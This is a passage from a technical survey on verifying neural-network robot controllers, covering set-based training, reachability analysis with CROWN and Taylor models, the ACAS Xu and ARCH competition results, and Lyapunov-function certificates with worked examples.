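| immrax | no result listed | 33 s |

The immrax result is for a slightly different system, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of every 0.2 seconds.

The ordinary controller takes longer to verify because its reachable sets are looser, so the tools have to split the starting set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. CORA could verify the ordinary controller only by splitting recursively.

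CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the specification for both controllers, so this benchmark doesn't show that set-based training made the robot safer. The training greatly reduced the computation needed to prove safety, and JuliaReach could prove the specification only for the controller trained this way. The benchmark also covers only one pair of networks on a small task.

### Training through differentiable reachability

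Set-based training limits how much the command can vary at each step, but small variations can still build up as the robot moves. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, penalise the build-up itself. Their program, DiffReach, computes the reachable set of the closed loop over many steps, in a form that training can differentiate. The loss is

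prediction or tracking error + λ log(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the reachable set's widths over all state variables and time steps, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Early in training the sets can become so large that learning is unstable. Shen and Chou therefore begin with a single step and lengthen the horizon gradually, while reducing the starting uncertainty from a larger value to the intended one.

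Training repeats this calculation many times, so it has to be fast. DiffReach computed 100 steps for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds on one graphics card.

Shen and Chou trained networks for a cylinder that pushes a T-shaped block across a surface and for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In tests on 1,000 random starting sets, their networks had much smaller reachable sets than ordinary networks and were only slightly worse at prediction and tracking.

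Long horizons remain difficult. The median volume of the quadrotor controller's computed reachable set was 1.9 times that of a set obtained by dense sampling over the basic horizon, and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude cases where the computed set became infinite, as it did in 42% of the long-horizon tests. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the long-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

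As in set-based training, the penalty is on the size of the reachable set, so a verifier still has to check that the set stays out of the unsafe area. For the block, the guarantee also applies only to a learned model of how it moves.

### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues tried robust training on their winged-seed drone, a plant with much more complicated equations. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and is meant to glide along a straight line. Its controller has only 11 hidden neurons and learned to imitate a conventional controller from nine simulated flights.

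For the robust version, they searched for the worst input near each training example and penalised the steepest change in output. They also evaluated networks trained with two differentiable logics, DL2 and Gödel logic, which turn a formula into a loss much as the STL margin does.

One requirement was that the network must command the drone to pitch down whenever it is above the line by at least a threshold y*. A lower threshold means tighter control. The network verifier Marabou could prove this for the ordinary network only at thresholds of 46 or more. Robust training and DL2 each lowered this minimum to 30, and Gödel logic lowered it to 27. The logic-based training had aimed for a threshold of 2, so a network trained with a loss derived from a formula can still be very far from satisfying that formula. For the matching requirement below the line, all four networks needed a threshold of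 42. The horizontal positions in the training data span only about 41 units, and Kessler and colleagues call guarantees with thresholds this large useless in practice.

The closed-loop result was better. Using CORA, Kessler and colleagues showed that the robustly trained drone would be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, from any starting height between 1.43 and 4.29. The reachable set computed for the ordinary network did not fit inside that band. However, the other five state variables each had a single fixed starting value, because the reachable set grew too large when more than one state variable could vary. CORA also couldn't handle the full equations, so they used simplified ones, and some computations still took over 8 hours. They add that the robust network may have learned the task better, which would explain part of the difference. Robust training helped in this study,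 but the tools could not establish how much it helped over a realistic range of starting states.

### What an easier proof costs

Controllers that are easier to verify are often more cautious. With the version of Wendl and colleagues' method that tolerates the largest input errors, the trained quadrotor controller climbs to its target altitude more slowly. When input errors are small or absent, it can perform worse than a controller trained the ordinary way. Training also takes longer. On the navigation task, ten rounds took 2.4 seconds with ordinary training, 4.4 seconds with a penalty on the controller's output set, and 12.4 seconds when the penalty also covered the second network, which estimates future rewards.

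A preference for smooth controllers can also conflict with the task. A robot heading straight for a pillar has to steer left or right, and a tiny difference in position may decide which. A good controller changes its command abruptly there, so even a small box of inputs produces a wide set of commands. A penalty on the width of that set favours a gradual change from left to right, and halfway through that change the controller commands the robot to drive straight into the pillar. Whether the reward outweighs the penalty depends on the weights the engineer chooses.

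Engineers also keep the networks small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no network in the ARCH competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. Wendl and colleagues trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but could test it only with attacks because existing verifiers do not support the robot's dynamics. It is therefore unclear how much performance a large controller would lose if trained for provability.

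Another drawback is that the network may adapt to one verifier. Certified training lowers a bound made up of the true worst case plus the slack from the verifier's approximations, and it can reduce either part. In the balancing robot, training reduced the recovery range by two degrees only to remove slack, and a more precise verifier could have proved the original controller safe.

The evidence suggests that most of the benefit of set-based training carries over to other verifiers, though unevenly. Wendl and colleagues trained with CORA's zonotopes and then tried four verifiers on the navigation task. All four verified the set-trained controller, although NNV needed 1,903 seconds, while only two verified the ordinary one. In the competition, set-based training made verification about 180 times faster in CORA but only 6 times faster in CROWN-Reach. The tools used different settings, so these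 speedups aren't directly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if the network had partly adapted to CORA.

An error in the verifier would be more serious, since training can exploit a wrong bound as easily as a loose one. This is a good reason to use a different verifier for the final proof.

### What to verify again after retraining

Retraining can change every weight, which can alter the output even for inputs that the new data never included. A proof about the old network therefore doesn't carry over to the new one, even in regions where nobody meant to change its behaviour. Shi, Li and colleagues note that even within a single training run, further training can create new counterexamples in boxes that had already passed.

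Training the balancing robot to meet one requirement can make it violate another. Its original certificate guaranteed a lean within 0.5 degrees from the fifth step on. After training reduces w to 0.3 to satisfy the motor limit, a start at 2 degrees gives leans of 1.9, 1.79, 1.67, 1.54 and 1.39 degrees over the first five steps, so the original guarantee no longer holds. An engineer who verified only the new motor limit would miss this.

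The new network has to pass every specification again, over the whole certified region. If the certificate uses a Lyapunov function, the verifier must check that function with the new controller, because the old proof covered the function only together with the old controller. Failure rates from trials of the old controller don't apply to the new one. If the engineers recalculated the input scaling from new data, they also have to translate the specification into the new scaling. If they changed the plant model, they have to redo every proof that uses it.

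When a controller's weights change, the parts of a proof that don't depend on them remain valid. In Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car in the crosswind, only the inequality on the network's output needs checking again, as long as the car model and the limits on wind and sensor error are unchanged.

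## How does a verifier prove what a controller will do over a few seconds?

A verifier has to cover infinitely many possible runs with a finite amount of arithmetic, so it calculates with sets of states instead of single states. It starts with a set of states, computes bounds on the commands the network can give anywhere in that set, and uses them to bound the next state. Repeating this from each new set gives an enclosure of the reachable set, which is the set of all states the closed loop can enter. The hard part is keeping the computed sets from growing much larger than the real ones.

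### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number in a calculation with a range. Adding two ranges means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, and a ReLU changes any negative end to zero.

The balancing robot follows x⁺ = 1.1x + u, with u = −0.5(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1), and its lean x can be anywhere from −2 to 2 degrees. Interval arithmetic, the crude method used earlier, bounds u in [−1, 1]. Since 1.1x lies in [−2.2, 2.2], the method bounds x⁺ in [−3.2, 3.2].

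This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. The true range of x⁺ is [−1.7, 1.7], yet the calculation doesn't rule out that a robot leaning 2 degrees will lean 3.2 degrees one step later.

Some of the excess comes from the loose range for u, and the rest comes from adding the plant's range to it. The upper bound of 3.2 combines a lean of 2 with a command of +1, which would push the robot further over, although the real controller always pushes the other way. A perfect analysis of the network wouldn't fix this, because even the true command range of [−0.5, 0.5] gives a sum of [−2.7, 2.7], which is still wider than the starting range.

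The error also compounds. In this example, each further step of interval arithmetic multiplies the range by 1.6, so after five steps the computed range of lean is ±21 degrees, while every real run is within 0.4 degrees of upright.

### Linear relaxation

A better method tracks how the command depends on the lean by bounding each neuron with two straight lines instead of two numbers. This is the idea behind CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 network verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

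Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from p to q. If p is at least zero, the output is simply z, and if q is at most zero, the output is 0. Only a neuron whose range includes both signs needs an approximation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ q(z − p)/(q − p).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

For the first neuron, z = x + 1 ranges from −1 to 3. With α = 1 the bounds are

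x + 1 ≤ ReLU(x + 1) ≤ 0.75x + 1.5.

For the second, z = x − 1 ranges from −3 to 1. With α = 0 the bounds are

0 ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.25x + 0.5.

The first neuron enters the command with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign. The largest possible command therefore uses the lower line of the first and the upper line of the second, and the smallest uses the other two lines:

−0.375x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.375x + 0.25.

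Adding 1.1x to all three parts gives

0.725x − 0.25 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.725x + 0.25.

For leans between −2 and 2, x⁺ now lies in [−1.7, 1.7], which is the exact range. The bound is tighter because the term −0.375x cancels part of the plant's 1.1x. Since [−1.7, 1.7] lies inside [−2, 2], a robot whose lean starts in [−2, 2] stays in that range after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

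Repeating the calculation from [−1.7, 1.7] gives limits of 1.37, 1.007, 0.608 and 0.365 degrees. These are the same values as in the hand-made certificate at the start, but a program could compute them without using the fact that larger leans stay larger.

The choice of slope α strongly affects the bound. With α = 0 for the first neuron, the upper limit on x⁺ goes back to 3.2. Verifiers therefore optimize these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training optimizes weights.

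In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards. It writes the output in terms of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with one of its lines, rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, and continues until only the inputs remain. Li and colleagues note that this takes about as long as computing a gradient. CROWN also needs a range for each neuron's input, which it finds by running the same procedure on the layers before that neuron.

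### Branch-and-bound

One pair of lines isn't always enough for a proof. Suppose the motor can't deliver a command above 0.6, and the verifier has to prove that the controller's output never exceeds that. The true maximum is 0.5, but the upper line, −0.375x + 0.25, reaches 1 at x = −2, so it can't prove this. The best possible slope, α = 0.25, lowers the bound to 0.625, which is still above 0.6.

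Branch-and-bound splits the problem. Cut the starting range at zero:

- For leans from −2 to 0, the second neuron's input is never positive, so its output is 0 and u = −0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5. A ReLU is never negative, so u is at most 0.5.
- For leans from 0 to 2, the first neuron's input is always positive, so its output is exactly x + 1. The upper line for the second neuron is now 0.5x, which gives u ≤ −0.25x, so u is at most 0.

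Both halves satisfy the limit, so the whole range does too. Splitting helped because the verifier had to approximate only one neuron in each half, over a narrower range.

In general, the verifier keeps a list of boxes it hasn't proved yet, computes bounds for each, removes those that pass and splits the rest. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics card. The verifier can split a box along its widest side, but often does better along the side where width times slope is largest, because that input loosens the bound most. Everett describes another way to save computation when finding the network's range of outputs. The verifier first runs the network on random inputs, then stops splitting any box whose output bounds lie within the range of the sampled outputs.

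Before attempting a proof, α,β-CROWN uses gradients to search for a counterexample, because one violation is enough to disprove the property. If the time limit passes with some boxes still unproven, it returns "unknown".

This method's weakness is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving the range of one input gives 2 boxes, halving 12 gives 4,096, and halving 48 gives 2.8 × 10¹⁴. A verifier can split neurons instead, treating each as either active (output equal to input) or inactive (output zero). With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds rule out most of these in practice, but even simple properties of ReLU networks are NP-complete to verify, so no known method is fast in every case.

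### From one step to a reachable set

The balancing robot moves in steps, but a real robot moves continuously while its controller runs at intervals, often every 0.1 seconds. Tools for the closed loop usually repeat the following cycle:

1. Bound the network's command by linear functions of the state, as above.
2. Hold the command constant until the controller's next turn, and enclose every state that the plant passes through in the meantime.
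3. Check this enclosure against the specification.
4. Take the set of states at the end of the interval as the starting set for the next one.

For the second stage, many tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a small interval that contains the polynomial's error. Suppose a robot's lean starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its current value, ẋ = x. For the next 0.1 seconds, 1 + t is a good approximation of the lean. The tool guesses that the error lies between 0 and 0.006. The lean at time t is 1 plus all the growth so far, and computing that growth from the guess gives 1 + t with an error between 0 and 0.0056. This new error range fits inside the guessed one, which proves the guess correct. If it didn't fit, the tool would try a larger range.

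The polynomial has the starting state as a variable, so it preserves the link between lean and command that interval arithmetic loses. Shen and Chou use CROWN for the network, although a tool could in principle push Taylor models through it too. They explain that linear Taylor models give loose bounds on a network and higher-order ones take too much computation.

### Why the enclosure swells

Each cycle adds some error from the network's lines and some from the Taylor model's interval. The shape the verifier uses to enclose the states can add much more. For example, a plant might turn every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of starting states then turns but stays the same size. If the verifier draws a new upright box around the set at every step, each box is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the computed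 one is 16 times as wide. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect.

Tools reduce this error by using shapes that can turn and stretch with the plant, such as zonotopes and Taylor models. But these shapes gain terms as the calculation proceeds, so the tools occasionally have to simplify them, which adds back a little error.

Swelling also accelerates, because a larger set gives each neuron a wider range of inputs. More neurons then need approximating, and the lines that bound them lie further apart. The looser command bounds make the next set larger still. This helps explain why Shen and Chou's enclosures became so much looser over long horizons.

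A controller that pulls the robot strongly towards its target counteracts this build-up of error, because it shrinks old errors while the calculation adds new ones. The balancing robot multiplies small leans by 0.6 at each step, so an error of 0.1 degrees falls below 0.01 degrees within five steps. Old errors don't shrink this way in a plant that drifts or amplifies small differences.

The usual remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and compute an enclosure for each. The union of these enclosures is tighter than a single enclosure for the whole set. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain state variables, as it did with the inputs of a network.

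### ACAS Xu, from the network to the aircraft

The history of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much a proof about a network differs from a proof about a closed loop. Its designers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for aircraft hardware. They tried replacing it with 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

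In 2017, general-purpose solvers could not handle this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested five of them on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The best solved three, and two solved none. Their own program, Reluplex, solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, and repairs these inconsistencies one by one. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

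Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that an engineer might want. For 42 of the networks, they proved two properties that rule out the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, which took about 11 hours of computing. Another property, about the score that a network gives to "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, held for 41 networks, and the check ran out of time on the other four. A related property failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

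Network verifiers have become much faster since then. For the properties it proved on many networks, Reluplex averaged at least five minutes per network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists ACAS Xu checks that several tools finished in under 20 seconds.

None of these properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. Researchers had also analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion, but their analyses of the full system had covered only small sets of starting states. In 2022, Bak and Tran attempted to analyse the whole operating range.

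Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all collision states, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million pieces.
2. For each piece, they computed the exact set of states from which the aircraft could have arrived one second earlier.
3. They rounded those states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point, and kept the points where the networks really gave the advice that led to the collision.
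4. They repeated this until no states were left, which proves that piece safe, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. In the second case they had a complete path to a collision.

This method needs no bounds on the network, because the program runs the network on each of finitely many grid points. It would work equally well for a network of any size, as long as the network has only a few inputs. The proofs cover only the rounded system, but Bak and Tran could confirm each collision by replaying its path on the original networks.

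Two of those collisions show what single-advice properties miss. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within their range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. Each piece of advice may have been reasonable, yet the aircraft collided. The other collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before it, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and its numerical value jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a likely cause. To rule out this behavior in advance, someone would have had to think of writing a property about the jump.

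The proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. An earlier forward analysis took 227 processor-hours with smaller networks and both speeds fixed. With the same fixed speeds, the backward method took 61 seconds on the larger networks. It is faster partly because it examines only states that could lead to a collision, but it also depends on aircraft equations that are easy to reverse. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis for more general plants and reports better performance, but it calls even the forward analysis of nonlinear systems "quite challenging".

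### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH competition shows most clearly what general-purpose tools can prove about closed loops. In 2026 it had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The 2025 edition had the same benchmarks and one more tool, NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Sasaki and colleagues report that the four returning tools proved, disproved and left undecided essentially the same cases as the year before. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the cart attached to a spring from 232 seconds to 66.

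The tools combine the methods above in different ways. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are like zonotopes but can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, entered only six cases. It also models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at intervals, which led to a different verdict on a single pendulum.

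These are some of the results for the other three:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 × 500 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | only for a much smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | not proved | not proved | only for a smaller starting set |
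| Airplane | not stated | violation found | violation found | violation found |

The quadrotor is the most realistic system successfully verified. It has 12 state variables, and its controller must bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, within a 5-second horizon. The three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere within ±0.4. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller succeeds from all of these starting states. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six values started within ±0.004, a range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so the region it certified is 10¹² times smaller by volume. Simulations suggested that the controller works from the full range, and CORA's proof confirms it, so JuliaReach failed on that range only because its analysis was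 too imprecise.

The quadrotor's other six variables, its angles and rotation rates, all start at exactly zero, so even CORA's certified region excludes a quadrotor that starts with a one-degree tilt.

The cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has only four state variables but was harder to verify. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 control steps, against 50 for the quadrotor, and each step adds error. The specification is also tight, requiring the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on. CORA proved this after reducing every side of the starting box to 40% of its length, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the volume. No other tool reported a proof.

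In the docking task, one spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that falls with the distance between them. Nobody has solved it as stated. CORA's enclosure blew up, although its simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set also leaves very little margin, because in its worst corner the spacecraft is at a distance of 99 with a speed of 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403. An enclosure only 2% too large in the wrong direction therefore contains a violation. JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds after halving the range of starting velocities, which moves that corner far below the limit.

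The airplane controller, which was trained by imitation, fails its requirement. It has to keep a simplified airplane's sideways position and its three angles within ±1 for 2 seconds, but when every variable starts at its highest allowed value, the airplane drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in under 7 seconds of computation. CORA and JuliaReach also computed sets that enclose the failing run, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors and does not prove the violation.

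The benchmark for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend, lets tools check a simplified version of the problem. An aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below and must not come within 100 feet of its altitude during the next ten seconds. Each second, the pilot can follow the instruction with up to three different accelerations, so there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. The organisers allow tools that can't handle all of these to follow a single rule, choosing either the middle acceleration every time or the one that brings the aircraft closer. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both cases safe. At 22.5 the aircraft was safe only with the middle acceleration, and at 25.5 and above it failed with both. The second rule isn't necessarily the worst case, because a gentler choice now could lead the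 networks to give worse advice a second later.

The tools' developers run them in the competition and tune the settings for each benchmark. An engineer without that expertise should expect more failures and longer run times on a new robot.

### How this compares with current robots

The competition's networks are tiny by current standards. The quadrotor's controller has roughly 9,300 parameters. OpenVLA, a 2024 policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements, has 7 billion, about 750,000 times as many. Nobody is close to computing a reachable set for a closed loop with a network of that size.

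For many robots, the number of neurons may be a smaller obstacle than the number of inputs. Network verifiers can already handle far larger networks when they check a single output, and controllers for walking robots can be quite small. But even the basic controller for a four-legged robot takes 48 inputs, against at most 12 in the competition. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, with only six values uncertain. Walking robots add another obstacle because their feet repeatedly hit the ground, which abruptly changes the forces on them. A tool that relies on smooth polynomials has to treat each contact separately, and if a foot lands earlier from some states in the set than from others, it has to follow both cases.

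Shen and Chou make the problem smaller by certifying less at a time, computing reachable sets while the robot is operating. Their planner proposes many sequences of actions, encloses the possible outcomes of each one in parallel, and favours sequences whose enclosures stay small and clear of obstacles. The robot carries out the beginning of the best sequence and then plans again from its new state. Each computation therefore covers a short horizon and starts only from the states the robot might be in now, not every state it might ever be in. They used this method on a physical robot that pushes a T-shaped block. However, the guarantee covers one plan at a time and doesn't ensure that a safe plan will exist at the next step.

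All of these methods are limited in how far ahead they can prove a controller's behavior. In the 2026 competition, the longest horizon any tool proved for a benchmark with its full starting set was 20 seconds, for the cart on a spring. Longer horizons involve more steps, more error and more pieces, and splitting cannot extend a 20-second proof to cover a working day.

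## How can a controller be certified for unlimited time?

The usual way to certify a controller for unlimited time is to find a quantity that decreases at every step, as friction lowers the energy of a swinging pendulum. If every step that starts in a region lowers the quantity and ends in the same region, a proof about one step covers all later steps. Engineers call this quantity a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose 1892 work is the origin of the method.

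### The Lyapunov conditions

Let x be the robot's state and x⁺ its state one step later, with the controller running. A function V is a Lyapunov function for a target state x* if, for some constant κ between 0 and 1,

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region,
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every state in the region.

Suppose that V is continuous, that the level set {x : V(x) ≤ ρ} is closed and bounded, and that the conditions hold everywhere in it. If a robot starts in the set, then after one step V(x₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x₀) ≤ ρ, so the robot is still in the set. The same argument applies to every later step, so the set is invariant, meaning that no run starting in it leaves. After k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏρ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Since V is zero only at the target, every such run converges to the target. The level set therefore lies inside the region of attraction, the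 set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target.

V = x² works for the balancing robot. At leans up to 1 degree, the next lean is 0.6x, so V drops to 36% of its value. Above 1 degree, the command saturates and the next lean is 1.1x − 0.5, which is smaller than x when x is below 5. Negative leans behave the same way, so V falls whenever 0 < |x| < 5. At exactly 5 degrees, the lean would grow by 0.5 per step without correction, and the motor's largest correction is also 0.5, so the robot stays at 5 degrees. Beyond that, it topples. The region of attraction is therefore every lean strictly between −5 and 5 degrees. A certificate on [−2, 2] is correct but covers only two fifths of that region.

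The guarantee gets weaker at larger leans. For leans up to 2 degrees, each step lowers V by at least 27%, but for leans up to 4.9 degrees the guaranteed drop is only 0.4%. A robot that starts at 4.9 degrees needs 39 steps to get below 1 degree. The Lyapunov proof requires checking only one step, while a reachability tool would have to follow all 39.

### A question about a box

Level sets usually have curved edges, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Earlier methods proved that V falls everywhere in a box and then took the largest level set that fits inside. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) points out that this approach requires V to fall even at states that the final certificate won't cover. For the balancing robot and a box from −6 to 6, this approach fails because V rises at angles beyond 5 degrees.

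They ask the verifier a different question. For every x in the box B, is it true that

(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B) or V(x) ≥ ρ?

Any state in the box with V(x) < ρ must satisfy the part in brackets, so its next state is also in the box with V below ρ. The part of the level set inside the box is therefore invariant. With B = [−6, 6], ρ = 24 and κ = 0.004, the statement is true for the balancing robot and certifies every lean up to 4.89 degrees.

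The new condition also certifies larger regions when V falls everywhere in the box. In one of their examples, a point on a plane moves a tenth of the way to the target at each step, and the box is a square around the target. The new condition certifies the whole square, while the older one certifies only the circle that fits inside it, or 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the ball would fill only 8% of the box. When Yang and colleagues tried the older condition on a simulated quadrotor, they always found violations during training, so they had nothing to verify.

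Many robot models use continuous time. For these, the verifier checks the rate of change of V, which is ∇V·f for a closed loop ẋ = f(x), and also has to check that the robot can't leave through a face of the box. Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN explains that the tool adds the operations that compute ∇V to the network and bounds them like any others.

States very close to the target are hard to verify because V(x) and V(x⁺) are both almost zero there. At a lean of 0.001 degrees, V = x² falls by less than 0.000001 per step. Most tools therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) note in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that such a proof doesn't establish convergence to the target itself. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong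 and colleagues (2025) leave out a small level set instead of a box. They prove that every run from the large level set enters the small one and stays there, which is enough for most practical purposes.

### Training a network to be V

For complicated robots nobody can guess V, so researchers train a second neural network for it, usually together with the controller. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

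where φ is a network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, ε is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are. The verifier therefore only has to prove that V falls and that the robot stays in the box.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried more restrictive architectures, including one that keeps V between two fixed multiples of the squared distance to the target. The ratio of these multiples limits how elongated the level sets can be. Training everything from random weights often failed, so they first trained the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then trained V for that controller, and finally trained both together. After a successful proof, they enlarged the box ring by ring without retraining.

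Most methods find the remaining violations with counterexample-guided training. Before this training, the two-stage method from 2025 estimates how large the region of attraction could be. The estimate relies on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is 0 at the target and rises towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so it marks the edge exactly. The method computes W by adding up the robot's distance from the target over a whole run and mapping the total to the range from 0 to 1.

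The balancing robot shows why this works. The leans add up to about 7.6 over a run that starts at 2 degrees and to about 157 over a run that starts at 4.9 degrees. From 5 degrees the total is infinite, because the lean never shrinks. Training then draws samples from both sides of the estimated edge and enlarges the box to include the states that successful runs pass through.

### How large are the certified regions?

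The table compares the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues, the certified training of Shi, Li and colleagues, and the two-stage method. Each entry gives the volume of the region and the time taken to verify it.

| System (number of state variables) | Counterexample-guided, 2024 | Certified training, 2024 | Two-stage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with strong motor (2) | 239 in 33 s | 505 in 1.8 s | 2,947 in 3.6 s |
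| Vehicle following a path (2) | 18 in 39 s | 21 in 3 s | 122 in 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | – | 1.35 in 2.7 s | 306 in 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 3.3 in 1.1 hours | 54 in 49 s | 6.6 million, not proved |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar (8) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 8.9 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 0.8 hours | – |
| Full quadrotor (12) | – | – | 1.2 billion, not proved |

Each volume is a product of quantities such as angles and speeds, so volumes are comparable only within a row. Even within a row, the comparison is imperfect because the two-stage results are for continuous-time models and the others are for discrete-time models.

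In high dimensions, a large increase in volume can come from a small increase in width. The 164-fold gain for the quadrotor with lidar corresponds to a region only 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight directions. The certified share of the box also shrinks as variables are added. With certified training, it is 88% for the pendulum, 8% for the cart-pole, 1% for the planar quadrotor and 0.1% for the quadrotor with lidar. The proofs also take more work, with α,β-CROWN examining 12 boxes for the pendulum, about 18,000 for the cart-pole, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar.

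The two unproved entries in the last column rest on weaker evidence. For the planar quadrotor, the researchers ran a strong gradient search for violations and found none. For the full quadrotor, they simulated more than a million runs, all of which converged. They proved only that a smaller level set for the planar quadrotor, {V ≤ 0.2}, is invariant, which doesn't prove that the quadrotor converges. In continuous time, a run can't leave a level set without crossing its edge, so they only had to check the thin band where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This still took 58 hours.

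CORA's 33-second proof for the 12-variable quadrotor in the ARCH competition was easier than a Lyapunov proof would be, because only six of the variables could vary at the start. A Lyapunov proof has to cover every combination of all 12 variables in the region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes high-dimensional verification as an open challenge for all neural Lyapunov methods.

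Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a different verification method, which checks V separately in each region of the state space where it is linear. V is a ReLU network, so it divides the state space into such regions, and their program lists them. Inside a region the gradient of V is constant, so only the robot's equations remain nonlinear, and the program can check that V is positive by evaluating it at the region's corners. Training and verifying V took 11 seconds for a pendulum with a neural controller and 53 minutes for a robot arm with two joints and four state variables. For the arm, the final check took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier both timed out after an hour.

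They report these results for whole boxes, such as ±22.5 degrees for each joint of the arm, but showing that V is positive and falls throughout a box does not keep the robot inside it. One of their test systems, which isn't a robot, shows the difference:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

Every run converges to zero, but a run that starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10 first reaches x₁ ≈ 810, far outside the checked box of ±10. These conditions therefore guarantee convergence only from level sets that fit inside the box.

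The checking software can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the code used in an earlier certificate for a six-variable aircraft model had skipped parts of the box. With the code corrected, the earlier training method no longer worked for that aircraft. The two-stage paper reports a similar problem in two earlier continuous-time methods, whose controllers did not hold the robot still at the target, so the claims of convergence were unsound.

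### Barrier functions

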